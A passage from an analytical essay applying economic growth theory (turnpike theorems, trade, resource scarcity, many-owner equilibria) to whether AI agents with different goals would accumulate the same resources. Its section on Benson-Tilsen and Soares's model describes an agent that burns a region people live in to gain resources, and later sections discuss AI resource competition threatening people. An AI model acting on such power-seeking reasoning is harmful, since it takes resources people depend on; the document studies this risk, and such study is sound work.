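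The bound can fail when extra time always helps. Suppose a year of paperclip research costs one unit, however rich the agent is, and each year of it raises the final number of paperclips by 5 per cent. The agent cannot do two years' work in one by spending more. Since stocks grow by 10 per cent a year, setting aside 11 units now pays for a very long programme, while a programme that starts next year needs only 10. Starting now is better if

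(x − 11) × 1.05 > x − 10,

which means a stock x above 31. An agent that begins with one unit crosses that line in year 37. It then does paperclip research in every remaining year, for 63 years if the horizon is 100 and for 163 if the horizon is 200, while the staple agent studies staples.

The two agents' stocks still look almost the same, even though the agents know different things for most of the horizon. The research takes about 3 per cent of the agent's stock in its first year, 0.6 per cent 20 years later and 0.01 per cent by year 100.

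How much goal-specific research an agent needs also depends on how much general progress helps with its goal. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research for progress to accelerate, so agents with different goals would all want them early. But faster algorithms may not provide broad capabilities that depend on scarce data. An agent whose goal needs such capabilities may have to start collecting the data long before the end.

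### What self-improving agents would still have in common

Unlimited increasing returns strengthen the claim that accumulation comes first. With dx/dt = 0.1 · x^1.5, a stock of 1 grows to 4 in ten years, but a small addition to the initial stock becomes eight times as large, because it also speeds up the growth of the rest of the stock. Using resources early for a final goal therefore reduces the later stock by more than it would under constant returns, where the same fourfold growth would make the addition only four times as large.

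There is no longer a shared steady path, but different goals can still lead to the same mix. In the economy of machines and designs, output from a given total is largest when the agent holds equal amounts of both. A planner who wants machines at the end and one who wants designs therefore hold the same even mix until the last output. Straying from that mix also reduces the final amount more than it would in the two-good economy. At 80:20, output is 0.64 of what an even mix would yield, and that fraction is squared in every later period. An agent that ends with at least a tenth of the best possible amount can therefore go beyond 80:20 only in its last three rounds of production. In the two-good economy, such an agent could go beyond 80:20 in up to ten periods, at any point in the horizon.

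Starting proportions lose their influence after one round, as in the two-good economy. The size of the starting stock matters much more than before, and its effect lasts unless agents reach a limit on how much they can hold.

In these examples, the bound on exceptions still holds for stocks, but agents' research projects can differ for a period that lengthens with the horizon. Someone trying to infer an agent's final goal might therefore learn little from the chips and power stations it acquires, and much more from a small research budget that does not contribute to its growth.

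## Trade with a larger outside economy

In Radner's theorem, an economy can use only what it has produced itself. AI agents are unlikely to face that restriction, since they can rent chips, pay for services and sell their work. If an agent trades with a much larger economy, its final goal has even less effect on how it produces. But an agent that starts out poor may then stay permanently poorer than other agents.

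### An economy that trades at fixed prices

In *An open expanding economy model* (1969), Morgenstern and Thompson added trade to von Neumann's economy. They assumed that the economy can export and import any amount of each good at prices set by outside markets. Output plus imports, minus exports, must cover the next period's inputs, and exports must pay for imports. Stolwijk, who applied the model in *Options for Economic Growth in Bangladesh* (1987), notes that it can describe a firm as well as a country. It can therefore also describe an AI agent that buys and sells.

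Stolwijk treats trade as an extra set of production processes, where exporting turns a good into money and importing turns money into a good. The enlarged economy has the same form as von Neumann's, so his results still apply. In Stolwijk's example, a closed economy has to run two processes equally and grows by a factor of 1.5. With trade, it drops one process, exports all it makes of one good, imports the other, and grows by a factor of 2.219.

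Morgenstern and Thompson found that an open economy can have a range of growth factors. Stolwijk attributes this range to the lower and upper limits they placed on the intensity of each process, not to trade itself.

### The two-good economy with outside prices

The two-good economy used to explain the proof has a total output of 2.2 × √(x₁x₂), which the planner can divide freely between the goods. Without trade, its value grows by a factor of 1.1 at support prices of (1, 1).

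Suppose a large outside market now trades one unit of good 1 for four units of good 2, so prices are (4, 1). The agent should take all of its output as good 1, which is worth more, and sell some of it to buy good 2 as an input. With wealth W, it can buy any inputs that satisfy 4x₁ + x₂ = W. The product x₁x₂ is largest when the agent spends half its wealth on each good, which gives x₁ = W/8 and x₂ = W/2, a ratio of 1:4. Output is then 2.2 × W/4 units of good 1, worth 2.2W, so the agent's wealth grows by a factor of 2.2 each period.

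For example, an agent with one unit of good 1 and four of good 2 has a stock worth 8. It produces 4.4 units of good 1, worth 17.6. It then sells 2.2 of them for 8.8 units of good 2, which returns it to the original 1:4 ratio with 2.2 times as much of each good.

An agent that wants only good 1 and an agent that wants only good 2 both do this in every period. The only difference is that one keeps the final output and the other sells it. The outside prices (4, 1) are now the support prices, and they determine the mix of inputs.

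Trade also removes the exceptions that Radner's proof allowed, because the agent can now exchange any stock at full value, both at the start and at the end. Even a single period away from the best mix therefore lowers the final result. For example, an agent with two units of good 1 and none of good 2 could produce nothing in the closed economy, but with trade it can sell one unit of good 1 for four of good 2 and start at the best mix.

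In real markets, buyers often pay more than sellers receive. Csernatony, Ligeti and Medvegyev (1984), in *A Nonlinear Open von Neumann Model and Its Application*, included this gap in a model for Hungarian economic planning, where a good's domestic price can't fall below its export price or rise above its import price. Suppose outsiders pay 0.9 units of good 2 for a unit of good 1, but charge 1.2 units of good 2 when they sell one. The agent can make either good equally easily, so it has no reason to trade, and the half-and-half turnpike remains the best path.

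### Fisher's separation result

The same reasoning applies to goals about when to consume. In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher (1930) imagined a landowner who can use land for farming, forestry or mining. Farming yields $450 a year forever. Forestry yields nothing for two years, $300 in the third year, $400 in the fourth, and $500 a year from the fifth year on. Mining yields $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year after that until the mine is exhausted.

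The owner can borrow and lend any amount at the market rate of interest, so each plan has a market value today:

| Interest rate | Farming | Forestry | Mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $9,000 | $8,820 | $9,110 |
| 4.5% | $10,000 | $9,920 | $9,280 |
| 4% | $11,250 | $11,300 | $9,450 |

Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and the owner wants a steady income. Mining is a better choice than farming, even though farming pays a steady income by itself, because mining makes the owner richer. The owner can lend out $1,544.50 of the first year's $2,000 from the mine and keep lending in later years. The loans and the mine together then provide $455.50 a year for ever, compared with $450 from farming. An owner who would rather wait for a larger income should also choose mining. By lending more at first, this owner can receive $516 a year from the fifth year on, compared with $500 from forestry.

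A loan and its repayment have the same market value, so borrowing and lending change when the owner receives income but not what the whole stream is worth. The owner can therefore exchange any stream of income for any other of equal value, and the plan with the highest market value allows the most consumption, whatever the owner wants to consume and whenever. Economists call this Fisher's separation result, because the choice of what to produce is separate from the choice of what to consume. The table also shows that the best plan is sensitive to prices, since a fall in the interest rate from 5 to 4 per cent moves every owner of such land from mining to forestry.

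The result assumes that owners care only about what they consume. An owner who loves trees might plant a forest whatever the interest rate. The result also requires an outside trading partner. Fisher pointed out that society as a whole cannot change its income by borrowing and lending, because it has no such partner.

### Size, contracts and credit

Fisher assumed that each person is too small to affect the interest rate, that there is no risk, and that everyone can borrow freely. He called the assumption of free and riskless borrowing and lending "a violent one".

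An agent that grows fast does not stay small. Suppose an agent in the two-good economy starts with a millionth of the wealth of the outside economy, which grows by a factor of 1.1 a period. The agent grows by 2.2, so its relative size doubles every period, and it would match the outside economy after 20 periods. Long before then, its sales of good 1 would push the price down:

| Price of good 1, in units of good 2 | Best inputs, good 1 to good 2 | Growth factor |
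|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1:4 | 2.2 |
| 2.25 | 1:2.25 | 1.65 |
| 1.44 | 1:1.44 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1:1 | 1.1 |

At a price of 1, the agent returns to the closed economy's turnpike. The price would also fall if outsiders learned to make good 1 as easily as the agent does. The high growth factor is therefore a temporary advantage.

Once an agent can move prices, its final goal may affect production again. An agent that wants good 2 eventually has to sell its whole stock of good 1. If selling it all at once would lower the price too much, the agent has to start selling earlier, while an agent that wants good 1 can keep its stock.

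Unreliable contracts matter less in this example. If one in ten deliveries of good 2 never arrives, a unit of good 1 buys 3.6 units on average instead of 4. Over many deliveries, this lowers the growth factor only to about 2.09, and the best input ratio becomes 1:3.6 for every agent. Trade stops being worthwhile only if fewer than one in four deliveries arrive. But if the agent depends on a few large contracts, its attitude to risk affects which ones it accepts, and agents with different goals may choose differently.

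Without credit, an owner may have to choose a plan by when it yields income rather than by how much it is worth. In Fisher's example, an owner whose whole capital is young forest, and who can't borrow against it, would have to starve or sell some of the land. With credit, even a very impatient agent can choose the most valuable plan. In the earlier example of a threshold stock, a stock of 10 yields an output of 15, but an impatient planner with a stock of 2 consumes everything at once. If that planner could borrow 10 units at 10 per cent interest, the threshold would disappear, because the planner could produce 15, repay 11 and have 4 left over.

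Lenders have to limit such loans, or the agent would have no best plan, because an agent whose wealth grows by a factor of 2.2 gains from every extra unit it borrows at 10 per cent. If lenders lend the agent as much as it already owns, its growth factor rises to 2 × 2.2 − 1.1 = 3.3. The limit affects how fast the agent's wealth grows, but the best mix is still 1:4.

### Why a late developer can stay poorer

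Trade affects agents differently depending on how much they start with. Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe (2000) studied a small country that has the same technology and preferences as the rest of the world but starts developing later. According to Kawagishi and Mino (2013), in *Time Preference and Income Convergence in a Dynamic Heckscher-Ohlin Model*, Atkeson and Kehoe found that this country never catches up unless it refuses to trade.

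In the model, countries trade two goods, but workers and machines cannot cross borders. Trade has to balance in every period, so countries cannot borrow from each other. One sector makes consumption goods, and the other makes machines and uses more machines per worker. The rest of the world has finished growing, and a small country takes world prices as given.

An invented example shows how the country gets stuck. Suppose that at world prices, each worker uses 10 machines in the consumption sector and 40 in the machine sector. In the rest of the world, a fifth of the workers make machines, so the average is 16 machines per worker. A closed country with fewer machines per worker would catch up. Its machines would be scarce and earn a high return, so its people would save and build more until they had 16 per worker, when the return would be too low to make further saving worthwhile.

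Suppose a trading country starts with 13 machines per worker. It can put a tenth of its workers in the machine sector and the rest in the consumption sector and use the same methods as other countries, so its machines already earn the same return as those abroad. If it built more, it would move workers into the machine sector and export more machines at an unchanged world price, so the return would not change. That return matches its people's impatience, so they keep the stock at 13 machines per worker.

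A country that starts with 5 machines per worker makes only consumption goods at first. Its machines earn more than those abroad, so it accumulates until it has 10 per worker, when its return equals the world's. If a worker's labour earns 20 and each machine earns 1, income per worker is 36 in the rest of the world, 33 in the country with 13 machines per worker, and 30 in the country with 10. These differences are permanent, although the countries differed only in their starting stocks. Trade has removed the poorer countries' reason to save more than richer countries do, but it has not made them worse off, since they could have refused it.

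As Ventura (2005) explains in *A Global View of Economic Growth*, when trade makes wages and returns to capital equal everywhere, diminishing returns depend on the world's stock of capital rather than each country's own. A country absorbs extra capital by shifting to industries that use more of it.

This also makes patience much more important. In the example, the return is the same at every stock between 10 and 40 machines per worker, so a country slightly more patient than the others would accumulate beyond 40, and a slightly less patient one would fall below 10. Under Fisher's result, an agent's goals don't affect which production plan is best, but its patience can still greatly affect how much it owns.

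### Larger countries, and ways to restore convergence

Claustre Bajona and Timothy Kehoe (2010) studied countries large enough to affect world prices. They found that opening trade can stop convergence or even cause divergence, depending on how easily the traded goods can replace each other. When richer countries accumulate capital, capital-intensive goods become cheaper relative to labour-intensive goods. This helps poorer countries, which mostly sell labour-intensive goods. But if buyers can easily switch between the two, relative prices change little and poorer countries gain less.

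*On the Dynamics of the Heckscher-Ohlin Theory* (Caliendo, 2010) also allows prices to change. A small country can grow without lowering the price of its exports, but a large, capital-rich country may face worsening prices when it trades with a large, labour-rich one. Even so, the country that starts with less capital per worker remains poorer in the long run.

Countries still converge in some versions of the model. *Convergence in a Dynamic Heckscher-Ohlin Model with Land* (Guilló and Perez-Sebastian, 2015) adds land, which is in fixed supply and cannot move between countries. Suppose each worker uses 12 acres in the consumption sector and 2 in the machine sector, and every country has 10 acres per worker. A country can use all its land and the same methods as the rest of the world only if a fifth of its workers are in the machine sector, which requires an average of 16 machines per worker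 across the country. A country with 13 machines per worker would need 11 acres per worker to stop there, but it has only 10, so it keeps accumulating machines until it catches up. This argument requires countries to have equal amounts of land per worker.

Preferences can have the same effect. Kawagishi and Mino show that the late developer catches up if people become less patient as they consume more, because poorer people then save more. The late developer does not catch up if people instead become more patient.

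Uncertainty can also restore convergence. In *Convergence in a Stochastic Dynamic Heckscher-Ohlin Model*, a small economy faces uncertainty and must balance its trade in every period. Its output and consumption fluctuate in the long run, but their average levels no longer depend on its initial wealth.

### AI agents as buyers and sellers

An AI agent can buy a far larger share of its inputs than a country in these models can. It can rent chips by the hour, hire people, and pay for access to a model that someone else has trained. While it is small, its purchases hardly affect prices. Fisher's reasoning then suggests that an agent's abilities and access to markets should determine its line of business, whatever its final goal.

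Buying services also reduces the advantage of size. In the earlier example, an agent that had to spend a fixed amount F on training every period shrank if its stock was below 3F. If it could instead pay a tenth of its stock for access to someone else's model, it would grow by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 at any size, as fast as an agent with a stock of 10F that trains its own.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) tested whether an AI agent can trade by putting a version of its model Claude in charge of a small office shop. In the first phase the shop lost money, and employees persuaded the agent to sell them tungsten cubes well below cost. An agent that can be talked into such sales is not choosing the plan with the highest market value, so Fisher's result does not describe it.

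In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. The agents first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*, the agents then posted listings, haggled and made deals without human approval. Anthropic ran the market four times, twice with its strongest model at the time and twice with a random mix of that model and a smaller one. Only one run led to real exchanges.

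The experiment shows that AI agents can complete trades for people with different wants. But the conditions differed from Fisher's. The agents bargained over prices instead of taking them as given. Anthropic supplied the money and promised to honour the deals, so the agents did not have to obtain credit or enforce contracts. An agent acting for itself would need some legal or practical way to do both.

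If AI agents become competent traders, late starters may have trouble catching up. An agent that can buy every input at fixed prices earns the same rate of return whether it is rich or poor. If two such agents reinvest everything, one that starts with a hundred times as much wealth as the other will keep that ratio. A fixed supply of land is unlikely to close the gap, because agents can buy and sell sites, and nothing gives each of them an equal share. A legal cap on each agent's computing power could work more like land in Guilló and Perez-Sebastian's model, since it would lower the return to further growth for rich agents first.

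### What trade does to the four claims

Trade gives the strongest support to the claim that different goals lead to the same mix of stocks. It can also settle cases that the closed economy left open, such as when the two goods were perfect substitutes. At outside prices of (4, 1), every planner does best to hold the cheap good 2 as an input and make the expensive good 1. This also holds in the economy with two turnpikes, as long as planners can divide output freely. If the outside prices were (1, 1), the ties would remain.

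An agent that can borrow doesn't have to accumulate before it spends on its final goal. It can spend now while its business keeps growing, and repay the loan later. An impatient agent has a reason to do this, but one that cares only about the outcome at the end does not. In Atkeson and Kehoe's model, a country stops accumulating once its return on capital equals its rate of impatience, while it is still poorer than the others.

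How an agent's starting point affects its later growth depends on what it can buy. If every input is for sale, the agent's starting mix of stocks stops mattering immediately, and only its starting wealth still matters. If some input is not for sale, like the workers in Atkeson and Kehoe's model, even the proportions of the agent's stocks can depend permanently on where it began. There is then no limit on how many periods a late starter can spend with a different mix from the others, whereas one that can buy everything may spend none.

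Trade also changes what agents with different goals all need, from the particular goods on the turnpike in a closed economy to purchasing power in a market. What they hold then depends on prices and on what they are good at producing, so an agent might accumulate great wealth without holding much of the energy or land that people need. But if energy and land became the most profitable inputs, agents with many different goals would all start buying them at once.

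## Resources taken from outside the economy

Von Neumann's economy never runs short of land, ore or fuel. AI agents would need energy, minerals and space for their equipment, and the natural supply of each is limited. An agent can buy these resources from others, but buying does not create more of them.

Under von Neumann's inequality, an economy that grows by a factor α needs α times as much of every input each period. A process that uses an acre of land gives back one acre, so if every process needs land and no more is available, α cannot exceed one. A process that uses up ore gives back less ore than it took, so if every process needs ore, α must be below one. Growth can continue only if new land or ore comes in from outside, which cannot happen in a closed economy.

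### A fixed resource

Suppose the two-good economy used to explain the proof also needs land and has 100 acres. Its total output is now

y₁ + y₂ ≤ √(100k), where k = 2√(x₁x₂).

Here k is the effective stock, which equals the total amount of both goods when the mix is even and is smaller otherwise. Doubling the goods without adding land raises output by only 41 per cent. A planner who starts with a total of 1 and reinvests everything will have 10, 32, 56, 75 and 87 over the next five periods. The total approaches 100, a stationary state in which output only just replaces the stock. Murphy's *Limits to economic growth* notes that Adam Smith, Malthus, Ricardo and Mill thought of growth as a phase because they saw land as the ultimate resource.

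A fixed resource changes when a planner should start pursuing its final goal. In the original economy, a planner who wanted paperclips made none until the last period. With the fixed resource, once the stock reaches 25, another unit adds less than one unit to output. If paperclips can be stored, the planner should stop growing the stock at 25. That stock yields 50 units a period, of which 25 replace the stock and 25 become paperclips. Over 100 periods the planner makes about 2,480 paperclips. It would make only 100 if it reinvested everything until the last period.

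A planner who wants staples, and can make them on the same terms, also holds 25 units in an even mix. But the two planners no longer look alike for 99 periods, because by the end of the second period one has a pile of paperclips and the other has a pile of staples. Because good 1 cannot be stored, a planner who wants it still reinvests everything and holds nearly 100 units, in the same proportions as the others but with about four times the stock.

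Planning errors also matter more for the comparison. Each period spent beyond 80:20 reduces the total by a fifth of one period's paperclips, and the loss does not compound as it did in the original economy. A planner whose total is only 10 per cent below the best could therefore spend about half its horizon beyond 80:20.

Better technology can raise the ceiling by getting more from each acre or unit of energy, but Murphy argues that this has limits. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 per cent efficient, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. He also argues that an economy cannot escape the ceiling by growing only in services, because food and energy would then have to become almost free. The services argument is about the money value of human economies. An agent whose goal is to produce paperclips or computation needs matter or energy for every unit,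 so the physical ceiling applies to it more directly.

### A resource that runs out

If an economy uses one unit of ore in its first year and 10 per cent more each year than the year before, a stock of 1,000 units will run out in year 49. A stock twice as large would last only seven years longer.

A planner with a long horizon therefore has to ration the ore, and this can reverse the usual advice to accumulate. Suppose a machine never wears out and can turn one unit of ore per period into either a paperclip or another machine. A planner starts with one machine and 1,000 units of ore, and wants to make as many paperclips as possible.

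| Horizon in periods | Machines the planner should build | Paperclips at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67 | 933 |
| 100 | 10 | 990 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Every machine uses ore that could have been made into paperclips, so building one is worthwhile only if some ore would otherwise be left over at the end. The planner accumulates less when the horizon is longer.

The final goal now matters from the first period. Suppose a staple needs a tenth of a unit of ore. Over 1,000 periods, a planner who wants staples should build nine machines, because one machine could not use up the ore in time. A planner who wants paperclips should build none. If planners could melt down their machines at the end, the paperclip planner would lose nothing by building extra machines. Fuel cannot be recovered this way, because burning it uses up its energy permanently.

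### A frontier that moves at constant speed

An agent that expands into space keeps finding new resources. If its frontier moves outwards at a constant speed v, after t years it has reached everything within a radius of vt. That volume, and roughly the resources in it, are proportional to t³. The growth rate of t³ is 3t²/t³, or 3/t, which falls from 30 per cent a year at year 10 to 3 per cent at year 100 and 0.3 per cent at year 1,000.

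Exponential growth must eventually give way to this slower growth. Suppose an economy uses one unit of resources in year 10, when 1,000 units are within reach, and grows by 10 per cent a year. It catches up with the frontier after about 162 years. From then on it can grow only as fast as the frontier, about 1.7 per cent a year at first and less later.

Murphy calculates that if human energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, after just over 400 years it would exceed all the sunlight reaching Earth, and after 1,300 years the Sun's whole output. Another 1,100 years of growth would require the output of every star in the Milky Way, but light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* cites a calculation by the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that processing power cannot keep doubling at its historical pace for more than 600 years,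 even if a civilization spreads at the speed of light. The cube law is only an average, and *exponentials vs the universe* points out that the usable energy within reach would grow in spurts because matter is concentrated in galaxies.

Delay reduces an agent's final resources much less at a frontier than in an exponentially growing economy. Over a horizon of 1,000 years, an agent that starts expanding ten years late reaches 3 per cent fewer resources. In an economy that grows by 10 per cent a year, the same delay would reduce the final stock by 61 per cent.

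Once an agent's probes travel at their top speed, more resources at home do not make the frontier move faster. The agent can therefore start turning the matter behind the frontier into paperclips, as long as the probes have what they need. Agents with different goals would then behave alike at the frontier but differently everywhere else. They would behave alike behind the frontier for longer if resources there had some later use, such as defence or research.

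### The Benson-Tilsen and Soares model

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that can take resources it did not produce. The model divides the universe into regions, each in one of a finite number of states. At every time step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's current state determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. Regions affect each other only through the agent's resources.

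"Resource" has a broad meaning here. A technology can be a resource that makes new actions possible. The model can represent space travel as a region that the agent can reach only after spending particular resources.

Like Radner's planner, the agent scores only the final state. It gives each region's final state a score, adds up the scores and chooses the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

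The theorems concern what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch. This is a plan for one region that always gives back the resources the agent puts in, and at some point yields new ones as well. Solar panels are their example of an action that pays for itself, since making the panels takes energy that they later pay back. The agent must also be able to carry out the plan with resources that it does not need elsewhere. For a region to which the agent is indifferent, they prove two results:

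- If a cheap lunch is compatible with a best plan, then at least one best plan takes new resources from the region.
- If those resources would also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, then every best plan takes new resources from the region.

The proof adds the cheap lunch to any plan that leaves the region alone. The region's own score stays the same and the score elsewhere rises, so the original plan was not the best. A third theorem extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Such an agent still takes resources if the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state can make to its score.

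The Bit Universe, the example in "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", contains a resource that runs out. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. Suppose people live in a region of 100 ones, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in another region, which starts with 100 zeros. If the agent leaves the people's region alone, it has to burn 50 of the zeros to turn the other 50 into ones. If it burns everything in the people's region, it can turn all 100 zeros into ones.

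Now suppose the agent values each one in the people's region at 0.4, compared with 1 in its own. It still burns them all, because each bit it burns there gains it half a one, on average, in its own region. At a value of 0.6, it leaves them alone. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) objects that human designers would presumably choose these values and could make the people's region count for a lot. The objection is fair, since the theorems do not show that indifference is likely. They do show that, for an agent to leave a region alone, its concern for that region must outweigh whatever it could achieve elsewhere with the region's resources.

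Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply to a different objection, that a powerful agent would ignore Earth because space contains far more energy. The agent could use both, so Earth is safe only if taking its resources would use up more than the agent gains. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in plants and other living matter. Burning the living matter would yield only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight. Sunlight would be the lasting reason to take the land, and collecting it could prevent people from using the land.

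The costs of taking outside resources can still deter the agent. An agent whose own stocks grow by a factor of 1.1 each period has few idle resources, and would not invest in a region that returned only 1.05. Human resistance would be another cost, and in the model the agent trades with people whenever trade yields more than force. The model also assumes that the agent can predict the effects of all its actions.

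Unlike Radner's theorem, these results do not need convexity, constant returns or a closed economy, but their conclusion is weaker. Both theories imply that agents with different goals have a reason to accumulate, but only Radner's predicts which mix of stocks they will hold and for how long. In the Bit Universe, two agents that favour different regions would both burn the people's bits, but each would also burn the region that the other wanted to fill with ones.

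### Whether every goal needs the same scarce resource

Even without a turnpike, agents could agree on what to acquire if one resource limited them all. Energy is the obvious candidate because every physical process needs it, but agents can need energy without being short of it.

Suppose two agents each have 100 units of energy and 100 of metal. One makes paperclips, each of which takes one unit of energy and ten of metal. The other performs computations, each of which takes ten units of energy and one of metal. The first agent runs out of metal after making ten paperclips and has 90 units of energy left over, so it needs more metal, and more energy would be useless to it. The second agent runs out of energy first, so it needs more energy.

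Suppose either agent can spend two units of energy to extract one more unit of metal from poor ore. The first agent can then make 14 paperclips, and energy limits it too. Energy is therefore likely to be the shared limit to the extent that agents can use it to obtain other scarce things. An agent that wants a particular painting or valley cannot use energy to obtain it.

### Energy and AI today

AI developers are already short of power in many places. The International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 in 2030, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity demand. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the agency's November 2026 outlook raises the 2030 figure to about 1,000. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres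 grew by 50 per cent in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030, an average increase of about 25 per cent a year.

This slowdown comes from bottlenecks in equipment and infrastructure, and does not mean that the world is running out of energy. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists the bottlenecks as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging, with delays measured in years. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for grid connections, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term.

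People can produce more of all these scarce things, given time, so von Neumann's assumption fits the next few years poorly but the next few decades better. It fails again over a century, because if data centres' electricity use kept growing at the projected 14 per cent a year, it would equal the energy of all the sunlight reaching Earth little more than 100 years after 2030.

AI still needs power despite becoming more efficient. The energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, but people use AI more, and newer uses such as video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query.

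AI companies all want electricity, but they get it from different sources. Kitson reports that by 2030, natural gas is expected to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and renewable sources about 70 per cent in the European Union. In China, coal is expected to supply nearly half of the energy for AI data centres. We would expect this pattern when one source can replace another. But these companies are all trying to run AI models, so the pattern is only weak evidence about agents with different final goals.

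### What scarcity does to the four claims

Resources from outside the economy most weaken the claim that accumulation comes first. Growth can stop being worthwhile early when land is fixed, and may never be worthwhile when ore is limited. The claim about a common mix holds in the land example but fails in the ore example, where a planner who wants paperclips and one who wants staples can have different mixes from the first period to the last. In that case, there is no turnpike from which to count exceptions. With fixed land, the number of exceptions is bounded only for planners whose total loss is bounded.

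With 100 acres, a planner who starts with twice as many goods makes only about six more paperclips over the whole horizon, whereas in Radner's economy it would stay twice as rich. A planner with twice as much land, however, makes about twice as many paperclips for ever. At a frontier, an early start matters less as time passes. Suppose two agents expand in separate directions and one starts ten years earlier. Ten years after the second starts, the first has reached eight times as much, but after 1,000 years it has reached only 3 per cent more.

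The loose form of instrumental convergence holds up better here than the turnpike theorems do, because agents with many different goals can still use the same energy or land. Scarcity also makes that overlap more dangerous for people. In von Neumann's economy, an agent can build more machines without leaving anyone else with fewer, but if it takes more land, less remains for others, and how much it leaves them depends on its goals and on whether anyone can stop it.

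## Many owners in place of one optimizer

Radner's comparison path requires a way to bring all the stocks together. In the two-good economy used to explain the proof, where production needs both goods, a market can do this without giving anyone control of both.

Suppose A owns one unit of good 1 and wants good 1 at the end, while B owns one unit of good 2 and wants good 2. At a price of 1 for each good, A swaps half a unit of good 1 for half a unit of good 2. Both now have an even mix, which grows by a factor of 1.1 each period. After T periods, A has 1.1ᵀ units of good 1 and B has 1.1ᵀ units of good 2. Their total of 2 × 1.1ᵀ units is the most a planner who owned everything could have made.

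### Negishi weights

The economist Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 why this works more generally. In a competitive equilibrium, all owners take prices as given, each does as well as it can at those prices, and supply equals demand. Negishi showed that a single planner would choose the same outcome by maximizing

λ₁U₁ + λ₂U₂ + … + λₘUₘ,

where Uᵢ is owner i's utility and λᵢ is a fixed weight. An owner's weight is one divided by the utility it would get from an extra unit of wealth. A rich owner usually gains little from an extra unit, so it has a large weight.

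Le Van and Vailakis (2001), in *Existence of a competitive equilibrium in one sector growth model*, use this device to prove that a growing economy with many owners has an equilibrium. They solve the planner's problem for every possible set of weights and find the prices for each solution. They then work out how much each owner would have to receive from the others, or pay them, to afford what the planner gives it. The right weights make all these payments zero. The method replaces a search for the price of every good in every future period with a search for one number per owner.

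Suppose two owners are equally patient, and each one's utility is the logarithm of its consumption. If their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the first consumes three-quarters of the total in every period. Their combined saving does not depend on the weights, so the economy grows along the same path whichever owner is richer.

Radner's theorem also extends to many owners who care only about final stocks. Negishi's planner divides any final stock among them to maximize the weighted sum of their scores. If doubling an owner's share always doubles its score, then doubling the whole stock doubles the planner's score, which satisfies Radner's condition on preferences. In that case, the total stock stays near the turnpike except for a bounded number of periods, and the owners' wealth and tastes matter mainly near the end.

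This result applies to the total, and individual owners can hold quite different mixes of goods. In the example, A could keep its whole stock in good 1 and rent half of it to B, while B kept its whole stock in good 2 and rented half of it to A. Someone who looked only at A's accounts would see a specialist in good 1.

### Equal patience

The best-known theorems about many owners concern people who consume along the way. Bewley (1980), in *An Integration of Equilibrium Theory and Turnpike Theory*, studied an economy with a fixed number of firms with diminishing returns and a fixed number of consumers who live forever. Each period, each consumer receives a constant endowment of goods that nobody can produce, such as labour, and a share of the firms' profits. All consumers have the same discount factor. If it is close enough to one, the economy converges exponentially to a state with constant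 stocks and consumption. Otherwise, the best plans may cycle or fluctuate chaotically.

The long-run state of Bewley's economy depends on who was rich at the start, because starting wealth helps determine the Negishi weights, which never change. If one consumer likes ships and another likes bread, the economy has more shipyards in the long run when the first starts out richer. The richer consumer can also remain a creditor forever and live partly on interest from the others.

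Makoto Yano proved similar results in 1984 for consumers with different tastes and endowments. He did not need smooth curves, but he assumed a technology with constant returns in which no other mix ties with the best one. In *The Turnpike of Dynamic General Equilibrium Paths and Its Insensitivity to Initial Conditions*, he showed that the influence of starting wealth fades as the discount factor approaches one. An invented example shows why. One owner has capital worth 100 and an income of 1 a period for ever, and another has only the income. Their relative wealth depends on how much the future income is worth today:

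| Discount factor | Value of the income today | Richer owner's wealth, as a multiple of the other's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1.01 |

Differences in the endowments themselves, such as skills or natural resources, still matter however patient the owners are.

Yano's result may offer little help to a poor AI agent. People have labour to sell, but an AI agent's labour comes from chips, which somebody has to build and pay for. If the agent has no endowment independent of what it owns, patience does not make its starting wealth less important.

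Epstein (1987), in *A Simple Dynamic General Equilibrium Model*, removes the influence of starting wealth by assuming that people become less patient as they consume more, so the rich save less eagerly. His economy has only one steady state, whoever owned the capital at first, and returns to it after small disturbances. In that state, more patient people own more, but not everything. Epstein argues that the assumption about patience is plausible on introspection, but concedes that nobody has yet tested it. An agent that values each additional paperclip as much as the first would not satisfy it.

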